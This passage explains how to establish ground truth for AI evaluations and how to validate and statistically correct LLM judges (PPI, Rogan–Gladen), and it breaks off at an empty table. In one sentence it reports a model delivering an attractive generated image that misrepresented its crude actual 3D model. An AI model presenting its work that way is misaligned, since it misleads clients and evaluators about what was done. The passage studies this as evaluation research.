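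Answer keys are less reliable for harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked them with outside specialists, repeated attempts by models, and a final review by their own experts. They confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the worked solution. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the text questions whose wording or answer changed, and from 33% to 43% on the full text set. The 689 uncertain questions fail the condition of availability, because the specialists on hand could not establish the right answer.

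The physics audit by Ansari, Sun and colleagues covered six benchmarks, including the physics part of HLE. Of 308 cases, the physicists attributed 194 to a flawed question or key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE physics rose from 47% to 79%, but most or all of that rise may come from the choice of questions. The auditors reviewed only questions that the model had failed in separate runs, so flawed questions on which it matched a wrong key stayed in. They also dropped 86 of the original 202 questions. If the model had scored zero on those 86, dropping them would alone have raised its score to 82%. The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter physics, is stronger evidence because it checked all 50 questions. The auditors repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score rose from 61% to 87% with the same grader, although clarifying a question may also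 make it easier.

Models can reduce the human work in such audits by choosing which labels people check. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models flagged 363 doubtful labels in a test of which meaning a word has in a given sentence, and people reviewed them and corrected 211. In *From Small to Large* (2026), models also made the decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the 136 objections. Removing those questions raised every tested model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. Fifty-nine of the objections were to questions where at least eight of the twelve tested models had agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and in 45 of these the reviewer's own answer matched theirs. Clinicians will have to settle whether the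 key is wrong in those cases or the models share a mistake. An audit that starts from models' disagreements with the key also cannot find errors that the key and the models share.

Later benchmarks often copy labels from earlier ones, including the errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions on which stronger models match the answer key less often than weaker ones, a sign that the key is wrong. One leading reward model, a model that scores answers for use in training, agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, compared with 38% for its peers. A model is unlikely to reach so many of the same wrong answers by reasoning, so it may have learned them from the benchmark.

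### Measured outcomes

An outcome is what happens when an AI's output is used, such as whether a molecule works in the laboratory, a patient recovers, or a customer pays. The drug-discovery system Robin uses outcomes as ground truth, accepting a candidate only after laboratory tests. Outcomes can contradict benchmarks. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks unaided.

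In protein design, the outcome that is measured can be far from the claim people want to make. A laboratory can measure whether a designed protein binds to its target. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, lists 85.1% for the related model Mythos 5.2 on a test of designing such binders. That score reflects a real-world outcome only if a laboratory measured the binding, because a software prediction is another model's judgment. Even measured binding is an early step towards a drug. The protein must also change what the target does, survive in the body, reach the right tissue and do no harm elsewhere. Each further test is slower and more expensive, so researchers can run it on fewer candidates.

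The agency could count the applications that arrive before the deadline. But that number also depends on the length of the form and on who consults the chatbot, so the agency would need to randomly assign citizens to one of two versions of the chatbot. Even then, the agency couldn't tell from a late application which sentence of the advice was at fault. Outcomes are therefore better for comparing whole systems than for labelling single answers.

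### Expert judgment

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can complete paid freelance work such as animation, architecture and data analysis. It contains 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The team left out search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. For every project, three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The team had first tried detailed checklists, but some work met the listed criteria and still fell below professional standards. Each evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, so the three evaluators need about 137 hours in total to assess one AI system on all the projects.

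The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all of that agreement could have arisen by chance because so few projects succeeded. The best system at the time completed 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree on 94.2% of it. The researchers rechecked every success to guard against the more damaging error of accepting failed work. They also expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

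Evaluation on this scale is expensive, which makes an automated judge appealing. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an attempt to build one. The team tuned the judge until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but the Center kept its human evaluators. Such a judge can miss problems like the one in a bathroom redesign project, where GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that came from an image generator and did not show its actual 3D model, which was crude. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice.

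The best score on the index had by then reached 15.8%, and Anthropic now lists 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures still depend on a judgment about what a client would accept, since no client has bought the AI's work. They also exclude tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with people.

### Lay judgment and AI-written labels

Ordinary users are the authority on some questions, such as whether they can follow the agency's instructions. The best-known source of lay judgment on AI is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. These votes are direct evidence of preference but weak evidence of accuracy, because a visitor who doesn't know that a scheme has a deadline won't notice when an answer omits it.

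Lay labels often come from unsupervised crowdworkers, and a worker paid per item can earn more by pasting each item into a chatbot. The resulting label looks human but isn't independent of AI. If an AI judge agrees with genuine human labels 82% of the time, and 30% of the labels come from a chatbot that agrees with the judge 95% of the time, the measured agreement is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, about four points too high.

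Workers who use the same chatbot will agree with one another, so the usual defence against careless workers, dropping those who disagree with the rest, can remove the people who answered for themselves. A better test is to plant questions that people answer correctly and popular chatbots get wrong. Supervised sessions are safer still, but cost more.

Raters can use AI openly and still produce labels that serve as ground truth if they commit to a label before seeing the AI's output. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it had its engineers judge each task themselves before they read the automated analysis. That order protects against the anchoring effect that Schroeder and colleagues found.

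### Are human labels stable enough?

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues argue that human labels are too inconsistent to be a gold standard. Their test, SAGE, assesses LLM judges without human labels. For each of 650 questions, a judge compares all 15 pairs of six answers, each in both orders, so a full run takes 19,500 verdicts.

SAGE measures two kinds of inconsistency. *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. *Total order violation* is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For example, no ranking fits the verdicts of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all come from one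 model. Twenty graduate students also took the test on a sample of 50 questions.

| | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Order violations, easy | Order violations, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Students | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

The students' instability figure is not directly comparable with the model's, because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students to stop them remembering their earlier answers. The students' figure therefore includes disagreements between people, while the model's includes only changes in its own answers. Students with different tastes would appear unstable even if each of them was perfectly consistent.

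A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always chose the longer answer would score nearly perfectly on both measures. Across 13 models, instability had a correlation of 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar, a test of judges, which is evidence that SAGE can work without human labels. But human annotators wrote LLMBar's answer key, so this evidence still depends on human labels.

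The students' results do show that a single person's label is poor ground truth when two answers are close in quality. The remedy is to measure the instability and allow for it. If we ignore ties and assume that the same share *q* of people prefers the more popular answer on every hard pair, two people disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Setting this equal to 0.332 gives *q* ≈ 0.79, so one person's label matches the majority view 79% of the time. A majority vote of three matches it 89% of the time, and a vote of five 93%. The majority view may still be wrong, and on some items more than one rating is reasonable. METR's 68% baseline is another way to measure the noise, and asking the same person twice would separate a rater's instability from disagreement between raters.

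Repeated human judgments are expensive. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full SAGE run costs under $7 with a cheap model and about $82,000 with human annotators, at $4.20 per comparison. But an anchor needs human labels for only a sample.

### The four kinds compared

| | Cost per label | Delay | Coverage | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and executable checks | Almost nothing to run, but a good task can take 40 expert hours to write | Usually seconds or minutes | Tasks with a result that software can check | Whether the key, tests or formal statement express what people wanted |
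| Measured outcomes | Often the highest, since each may need a laboratory test or a trial | Days to years | Outputs that someone has used or tested | Which part of the output caused the result, and effects outside the measurement |
| Expert judgment | Roughly 7 to 12 minutes per comparison in these studies, times the number of experts | Hours to weeks | Most work that an expert can inspect | Whether the work succeeds in use |
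| Lay judgment | Under a minute for a short text, longer for a long one | Hours to days | Whatever users can understand | Errors that users cannot see |

An evaluator can use a slow, expensive source of ground truth to check a fast one. The agency might have officials label a sample of answers every week and compare their labels with the application records twice a year. If citizens who received passing answers are no more likely to apply in time than similar citizens who received failing answers, the officials are grading the wrong thing, even if they agree with one another.

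## What agreement with human labels does and does not show

Suppose the agency chooses its officials' labels as the anchor. The usual next step is to have the officials label a random sample of answers, run the judge on the same sample and compute how often its labels match theirs. If the match rate looks high enough, the judge grades everything from then on. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) describe a similar routine in research, which typically ends with a correlation between the judge's scores and some reference. They warn that this correlation captures only one aspect of validity.

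The agency then relies on the judge to agree with the officials on answers outside the sample, to give the chatbot roughly the right average score, to rank two versions of the chatbot correctly, and to keep doing all three as the chatbot changes. The sample directly supports only the first of these. If the judge agreed with the officials on 85 of 100 randomly chosen answers, its agreement rate on similar answers is probably between about 77% and 91%, provided nobody used those 100 answers to tune the judge's prompt.

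### One agreement rate, many possible scores

With the hundred graded answers, a lenient judge and a harsh one had the same agreement rate but opposite biases. Take the officials' labels as the truth for now. With *a* for the system's true score, *s* for the judge's sensitivity and *f* for the share of bad answers that it passes, as before,

judge bias = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − s)

Bias is the difference between these two terms and disagreement is their sum, so knowing the agreement rate leaves the bias open.

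Suppose the chatbot is truly right 60% of the time and the judge agrees with the officials on 85% of answers. The table shows three judges that fit this description, each grading 1,000 answers.

| Judge | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | Pass rate | Judge bias | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors lenient | 150 of 400 | 0 of 600 | 75% | +15 points | 0.67 |
| Errors balanced | 75 of 400 | 75 of 600 | 60% | 0 | 0.69 |
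| All errors severe | 0 of 400 | 150 of 600 | 45% | −15 points | 0.71 |

The three judges have similar kappas, and the severe judge has the highest. On a widely used scale, any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, so all three judges would fall in that category even though their scores for the same chatbot span 30 points.

Correlation is an even weaker test, since a constant error doesn't affect it. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 judges compared answers with a reference answer on 1,994 items that three experts had also graded. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Nine of those failed a second test because their kappa with the experts was more than one standard deviation below the experts' kappa with one another.

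An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting separately how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it rejects good ones. The evaluator can calculate both rates from the labelled sample, though the first will be rough if the sample contains few bad answers.

### When a judge gets the order wrong

The agency might tolerate a wrong average if the judge at least ranked the chatbot's versions correctly. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that high agreement with human labels does not guarantee correct rankings. If the agreement rate is *r*, the judge's average score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − *r*, and this bias can differ from one system to the next. The ranking is therefore certain only when true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 30 points at 85% agreement. At that rate, a version of the chatbot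 that is right 60% of the time could score 75%, while a better version that is right 80% of the time scores 65%.

Leading models often differ by only a few points. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about its errors, a judge would have to agree with human labels more than 99% of the time on every such model to rank them reliably. Showing this for one model with 95% confidence would take about 300 labelled answers with no disagreements. People rarely agree with one another that often on open-ended work, so hardly any judge could meet this threshold.

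That is a worst case, and rankings are often still correct. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system, a better system always gets a higher score. Take the judge from the first table of a hundred answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. It passes 66% of the answers from a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, and 84% from one that is right 90% of the time. The order is correct, but a true difference of 30 points appears as 18. The judge is 6 points too lenient on the first chatbot and 6 points too severe on the second, even though its agreement with the truth is higher on the second (88%, compared with 82%). The Center for AI Safety's judge of freelance work also ranked the models in nearly the right order despite its leniency.

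The judge ranks systems in the wrong order when its error rates differ enough between them. A preference for its own or related models can cause this, and so can a lack of knowledge if the judge grades answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose the judge would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets all 100 right. On the 10 questions A gets wrong, the judge is also wrong and gives the same answer, because there are only two options. It therefore marks A correct on 90 questions. It marks B correct on only 80, because it treats B's 20 extra correct answers as mistakes. Among models that get right everything the judge gets right, each further point of accuracy lowers the measured score by a point, so the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

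Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, but Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that better classifiers tend to be right wherever worse ones are. They tested the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In one test, GPT-4, which answers 84% of MMLU correctly, judged systems that included Claude Sonnet and two fictitious versions of it, made by replacing wrong answers with right ones. In the other, Llama-3 70B, which answers 79% correctly, judged the ten best models on a 2024 leaderboard. Both judges produced rankings far from the true order, although Llama did not fully reverse it. The effect is weaker when a question has more than two options, because the judge and the system can both be wrong but choose different answers. A judge with a verified answer key avoids the effect, and a judge whose task is much easier than the task it grades may avoid it too.

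### A test for replacing an annotator

Officials make mistakes too, so perhaps the judge should only have to do as well as another official would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. For pass-or-fail labels it runs as follows:

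1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the annotator left out.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a margin from the annotator's figure, because human labels cost more, and test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
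5. Repeat for each annotator, with a stricter threshold for significance to allow for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three officials label 100 answers. One official is left out and compared with the judge on how well each matches the other two. The judge matches them better on 8 answers, the official does on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 0.88 and the official 0.92. With a margin of 0.15, the judge has to beat 0.77, and the difference is significant (p ≈ 0.008). The judge therefore counts as beating an official who agreed with colleagues more often than it did. With a margin of 0.10, the judge has to beat 0.82, and the difference is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.09). If the other two officials produce the same figures, the margin alone determines whether the judge passes, so the agency should fix the margin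 before it sees the results.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and nine of the datasets had at least one combination that passed. A pass justifies using the judge instead of one more annotator from the same group, on items like those in the sample, if the margin reflects the value of the saving.

But the test compares the judge and each annotator with the other annotators, because it assumes no gold labels are available. If all the officials mistakenly think their task is to check the eligibility rules, a judge that makes the same mistake passes, and one that detects the missing deadline may fail.

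Passing also doesn't show that the judge's average score is accurate. Suppose each of twenty officials mislabels 15% of answers, some through leniency and some through severity. If they divide a thousand answers among themselves, most of those errors cancel in the overall pass rate. A judge that mislabels 15%, but always leniently, may be as accurate as any of them on a single answer and still overstate the pass rate by 15 points.

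### Where the disagreements fall

A single agreement figure also averages over criteria, and a judge can fail completely on one of them. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with six Rwandan clinicians on 524 responses to questions from community health workers. Language models wrote some of the responses, and other clinicians wrote the rest. Two clinicians scored each response from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria and discussed any scores that were more than a point apart. A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability.

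Claude 4.1 Opus did best, matching the clinicians on 4 of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. None of the five judges matched the clinicians on demographic bias (bias by age, gender, race, ethnicity or income). The judges gave nearly every response a perfect score, while the clinicians found fault with some. Raw agreement can hide this failure when the flaw is rare. If 5 responses in 100 are biased, a judge that never detects bias still agrees with the clinicians on the other 95.

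The judges agreed with one another more than the clinicians did, with an average kappa of 0.53 between judges and 0.32 between clinicians. The average between a judge and a clinician was only 0.22, so agreement between judges was a poor guide to agreement with people. The clinicians are also an imperfect standard, and they tended to rate responses by fellow clinicians more highly. Williams and colleagues treat this as a bias, although those responses may have suited Rwandan conditions better. They also accept that a judge may sometimes disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the correct answer. All five judges date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

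When AI models mark essays, their errors depend on the quality of the work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, gave 761 psychology assignments from three British universities to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. At each university, each model's marks were on average 1 to 4 points out of 100 below the human marks. But the models over-marked work that people had placed below 50 by an average of 11.6 points, and under-marked First-class work (70 or above) by 11.9. Two assignments that people had marked 10 points apart received machine marks only 2.5 to 3 points apart.

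Human error accounts for part of that bunching. If one marker gives an essay an unusually low mark, some of the shortfall is probably that marker's error, and a second marker would tend to give a mark nearer the middle. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which two human markers' marks on compulsory psychology units correlated at 0.47 to 0.93. If both markers use the same range of marks, a 10-point difference in one's marks would tend to shrink to between 4.7 and 9.3 points in the other's. The models shrank such differences much further, and their marks were less spread out than the human marks at every university.

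Bunching matters because decisions depend on the extremes. A judge that marks nearly every essay around 61 will look accurate in a class of average students but can't identify the best work or the failures. The three models' combined marks fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

A judge and a person may give a text the same mark based on different features of it. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each text, such as its length and range of vocabulary. The average mark from three models was associated with 20 of them, and the human mark with 5. Some of that difference is statistical, because averaging removes noise that can hide an association, and at Nottingham the machine mark did not have the stronger associations overall. But if a judge does reward features that people discount,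 students who learn which features those are can raise their marks without writing better essays, and the judge's marks will then no longer agree with human marks as they did before.

### A judge that always picks the same side

In 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared peer reviews by people and by AI. Inside Higher Ed reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays its reviewers, and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI-written review in 100% of the pairs. Three former journal editors ranked 10 randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI-written review in 87%.

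The editors' preference is evidence that AI reviews can impress experienced readers, but their agreement with the judge doesn't validate the judge. A program that always picked the AI-written review without reading either one would agree with the editors as often as the judge did and would also have a kappa of zero. The judge could still be accurate, because a perfect judge would give the same verdicts if the AI reviews really were better every time. Distinguishing these two possibilities would require pairs in which the human review was clearly better.

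Ten pairs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the AI review had won nine of ten independent pairs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that neither the editors nor the judge saw the papers under review, so they could tell whether a criticism was clear and well organised but not whether it was correct. He also notes that there was no test to separate form from substance. Using a judge from a different company than the reviewer reduces the risk of self-preference, but both models may still favour the way AI systems write. One way to address this is to have a model rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their content, then repeat the comparison with readers who have the papers and can check each criticism.

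### When to validate again

Agreement with human labels is specific to the judge, the task and the system being graded, so changing any of them, or even just the judge's prompt, can make an earlier validation obsolete. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each of the three models on a separate set of 153 assignments. Gemini's typical error (root-mean-square) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. No prompt was best for all three models. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini less accurate. Telling them to avoid bunching their marks didn't help either. An agency that replaces its judge with a newer model therefore can't assume that the old prompt still works.

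Agreement also depends on the task. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots. They conclude that a judge's validity depends on how far markers can tie marks to explicit criteria. Medical evaluations show a similar contrast. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched human judges on all 34 criteria in OpenAI's HealthBench, where clinicians wrote specific requirements for each case. In their own study, which used general criteria and 5-point scores, no AI judge matched humans on more than four criteria. GPT-5 was also harsher in Kinyarwanda than in English, while MedGemma was more lenient.

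A task can also look unchanged and still need a new validation. The same models with the same prompts had an average error of 5.2 points at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the mix of strong and weak work explained only about an eighth of that gap. Even among essays with human marks in the 60s, where the models usually did best, the error was 2.4 points at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan. The direction of the bias can change too. Cardiff University reports that the models in a separate study of essay marking also bunched marks in the middle, but that their averages were higher than the human ones in all but one case. Adding a few points, which suited Claude in the three-university study, would have moved most of those averages further from the human ones.

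A change in the system being graded is the easiest to overlook, because the judge and its instructions stay the same. *Who Judges the Judge?*, a study of French medical questions by Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, found that judges' verdicts were affected by which system had written the answer. Human labels on last year's chatbot therefore don't establish how the judge will treat a newer one. The risk of relying on old labels is greatest when developers have used the judge to choose between versions.

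Records make such changes easier to notice, because a later user can compare them with the present situation. Chehbouni and colleagues propose five reporting cards with 45 questions, covering the context, the criteria, the trials of different judges, the final set-up and the judge's own evaluation. Teams record the model's version and the date of access, the prompt, which alternatives they tried, and how they plan to maintain or retire the judge. The cards do not specify how much agreement is enough, and none of the questions asks specifically for the judge's bias on each system. A team could complete every card and still report only a correlation, so the agency should add the number of good answers the judge failed and bad answers it passed for each version of the chatbot.

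Repeated validation also requires people who are available to do the labelling. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the essay-marking project, advises universities to test a system on their own assignments before using it and to monitor it continuously afterwards. It warns that universities that have moved staff and money elsewhere may struggle to keep collecting good human marks or to return to human marking.

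## Correcting a judge's scores with a small human-labelled sample

The labels that the agency collects to validate its judge can also correct the judge's scores. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 of the chatbot's answers and passes 66% of them. Officials label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same traffic, and the judge grades those as well. The judge has the error rates from the first table of a hundred answers, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The true share of good answers is 60%, though nobody at the agency knows that. A sample that happened to mirror the whole perfectly would look like this:

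| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Officials fail | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

An estimate's *standard error* is the typical size of its error from random sampling. If the estimate has no other error, the truth lies within about two standard errors of it 95% of the time. The judge's raw pass rate has a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34 / 10,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 65% to 67%. The interval is narrow but misses the truth by five points, and grading more answers would only narrow it around the wrong value. The officials' 200 labels don't have this bias, but their standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points. A correction combines the judge's large sample with the officials' small one.

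### Inverting the judge's error rates

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. With *a* for the true share of good answers, *s* for the judge's sensitivity and *f* for the share of bad answers that it passes, the earlier formula for the pass rate can be written as

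p = f + a·(s − f)

Solving for *a* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

a = (p − f) / (s − f) = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the labelled sample, the judge passed 108 of 120 good answers (s = 0.90) and 24 of 80 bad ones (f = 0.30), so the estimated share of good answers is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60. At these rates, the judge would pass 30% of the answers if all of them were bad and 90% if all of them were good. Its pass rate of 66% is 36 points into that 60-point range, or 60% of the way from all bad to all good.

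Statisticians call the denominator *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. The formula fails at 0 because the pass rate then contains no information about quality. The formula can also give impossible estimates. If a very poor chatbot had a pass rate of 25%, its estimated share of good answers would be −8%. Lee and colleagues therefore cut their intervals off at 0 and 1.

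### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's average over everything else:

PPI estimate = judge's average on the 10,000 + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the 200

In the sample, the judge passed 24 bad answers and failed 12 good ones. It therefore passed 12 more answers than the officials did, or 6% of the 200, so the estimate is 66% − 6% = 60%. If the sample is random, it doesn't systematically overstate or understate the judge's average error on all the answers, so the subtraction removes the bias whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes.

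The same arithmetic works for scores. If a judge's average score is 3.9 out of 5, and its scores on the labelled sample average 0.4 above the officials', the corrected average is 3.5. Rogan–Gladen can be extended to recover the whole distribution of scores, but this takes more labels because the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge replaces each true score with each of the others. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that bunched 1,000 reviews towards the middle of a six-point scale, much as the AI markers bunched essay marks. The judge rated about 312 reviews "weak accept" when only 250 belonged in that category, and the correction reduced the count to about 265.

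### Weighting the judge by its usefulness

Plain PPI counts each pass as one full good answer. In the labelled sample, however, 108 of the 132 answers that the judge passed were good (82%), as were 12 of the 68 that it failed (18%). A pass therefore raises the chance that an answer is good by 64 points, not 100. The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only in proportion to its usefulness:

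PPI++ estimate = human average on the 200 + w × (judge's average on the 10,000 − judge's average on the 200)

This estimate is the average of the human labels alone when the weight *w* is 0, and plain PPI when *w* is 1. The best weight here is 0.64 × 10,000/10,200 ≈ 0.63, where the second factor allows for the small sampling error in the judge's average on the 10,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for pass-or-fail labels and a large random sample, no standard estimator has a smaller standard error than PPI++ with the best weight.

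The table gives standard errors in percentage points for this judge and for a weaker one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.70.

| Method | Original judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| PPI | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tried on votes from Chatbot Arena, although with a judge on an easier benchmark it did better than the labels alone. Plain PPI helps with the first judge but hurts with the second. Only PPI++ improves on the labels alone with both judges, because it gives a poor judge less weight.

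### Two kinds of bad luck

The differences come from how each method responds to an unrepresentative sample. A random sample can contain too many good answers, or the judge can do unusually badly on the answers it contains. The table shows one example of each. In the first, 130 of the 200 answers are good, and the judge has its usual error rates. In the second, 120 are good, as expected, but the judge is unusually lenient, passing 112 of the good answers and 28 of the 80 bad ones. The true share of good answers is 60% in both cases, and PPI++ uses the weight of 0.63.

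| | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many good answers in the sample | 65.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 63.1% |
| Judge unusually lenient in the sample | 60.0% | 53.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |

The labels alone are wrong only in the first sample. Rogan–Gladen is wrong only in the second, because it takes nothing from the sample except the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the 200 answers were good. That makes it immune to the first kind of bad luck but fully exposed to the second, which it then magnifies. Its variance is

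[p(1 − p)/10,000 + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/80 + a²·s(1 − s)/120] / (s − f)²

The square root of the top line is 2.7 points, and dividing by s − f = 0.6 raises it to 4.4. The divisor for the weaker judge is 0.4.

PPI avoids the division. In the first sample, the judge passes 69% of the labelled answers but only 66% of the 10,000, a sign that the labelled ones are better than average, so PPI moves the estimate from 65% to 62%. Its variance is

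p(1 − p)/10,000 + [d − (p − a)²]/200

where *d* is the share of answers on which the judge and the officials disagree, here 36/200 = 0.18. PPI beats the labels alone only if the difference between judge and human varies less from answer to answer than the human labels themselves do. For the original judge the two variances are 0.176 and 0.24, and for the weaker one they are 0.296 and 0.24.

PPI++ is not the most accurate method in either sample, but it makes no large errors in either direction. With the best weight, its variance is the variance from using the labels alone multiplied by 1 − ρ² × 10,000/10,200, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels (0.62 for the original judge). Since ρ² can't be negative, even a bad judge doesn't increase the variance. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the labelled sample, and with few labels a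 poor estimate can cancel the benefit.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a case in which corrected scores could be compared with a measured outcome. Amazon had three versions of a production search system, 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgments. The judge's raw scores couldn't separate the versions, but the scores corrected with PPI++ ranked them. An experiment with live customers confirmed the ranking, and the top version raised daily sales by about 4%. One success is limited evidence, since a random ordering of three versions would be right one time in six.

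### What the corrections assume

PPI and PPI++ require the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers being scored. Suppose the officials label 200 answers that citizens complained about, of which only 50 are good. With its usual error rates, the judge passes 45 of the good answers and 45 of the 150 bad ones. It therefore passes 90 answers while the officials pass 50, an average error of 20 percentage points, and PPI would lower the pass rate too far, from 66% to 46%. Labelling only the answers that the judge scored with low confidence would also bias the estimate of its average error, unless the evaluator reweighted them.

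The labelled answers must also not be used to build the judge. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even adjusting the prompt after looking at the disagreements counts as cheating. If the agency revised the prompt until the judge matched all 200 labels, the measured error and the correction would both be zero, but the judge would still make mistakes on the other 10,000 answers. Even without any tuning, perfect agreement on a small sample is weak evidence. A judge that is wrong on nearly 10% of answers still has a 5% chance of matching all 30 labels in a random sample.

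None of the methods can correct the officials' own mistakes, and an error that all the officials share carries over in full to the corrected score. If the officials in the example wrongly pass 10 of the 80 bad answers, they pass 130 of the 200 instead of 120, and Rogan–Gladen, PPI and PPI++ all give 65%. The standard error doesn't reflect this mistake because it measures only random variation from sampling.

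In simulations by Chen and colleagues with about 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction was noticeably biased, because it divides by a difference that so few labels can't estimate precisely. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 labels for each system or group being compared, and his software, evalstats, reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

### When the chatbot changes after the labelling

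Fresh random labels are expensive, so an agency may want to reuse old ones. Whether it can depends on what has changed. The table reuses the 200 labels from the original chatbot in two situations. In the first, the developers have raised the true share of good answers to 80%, and the judge's error rates are unchanged. The second is the collapsed judge from earlier, which passes 90% of the answers although only 60% are good.

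| | Truth | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
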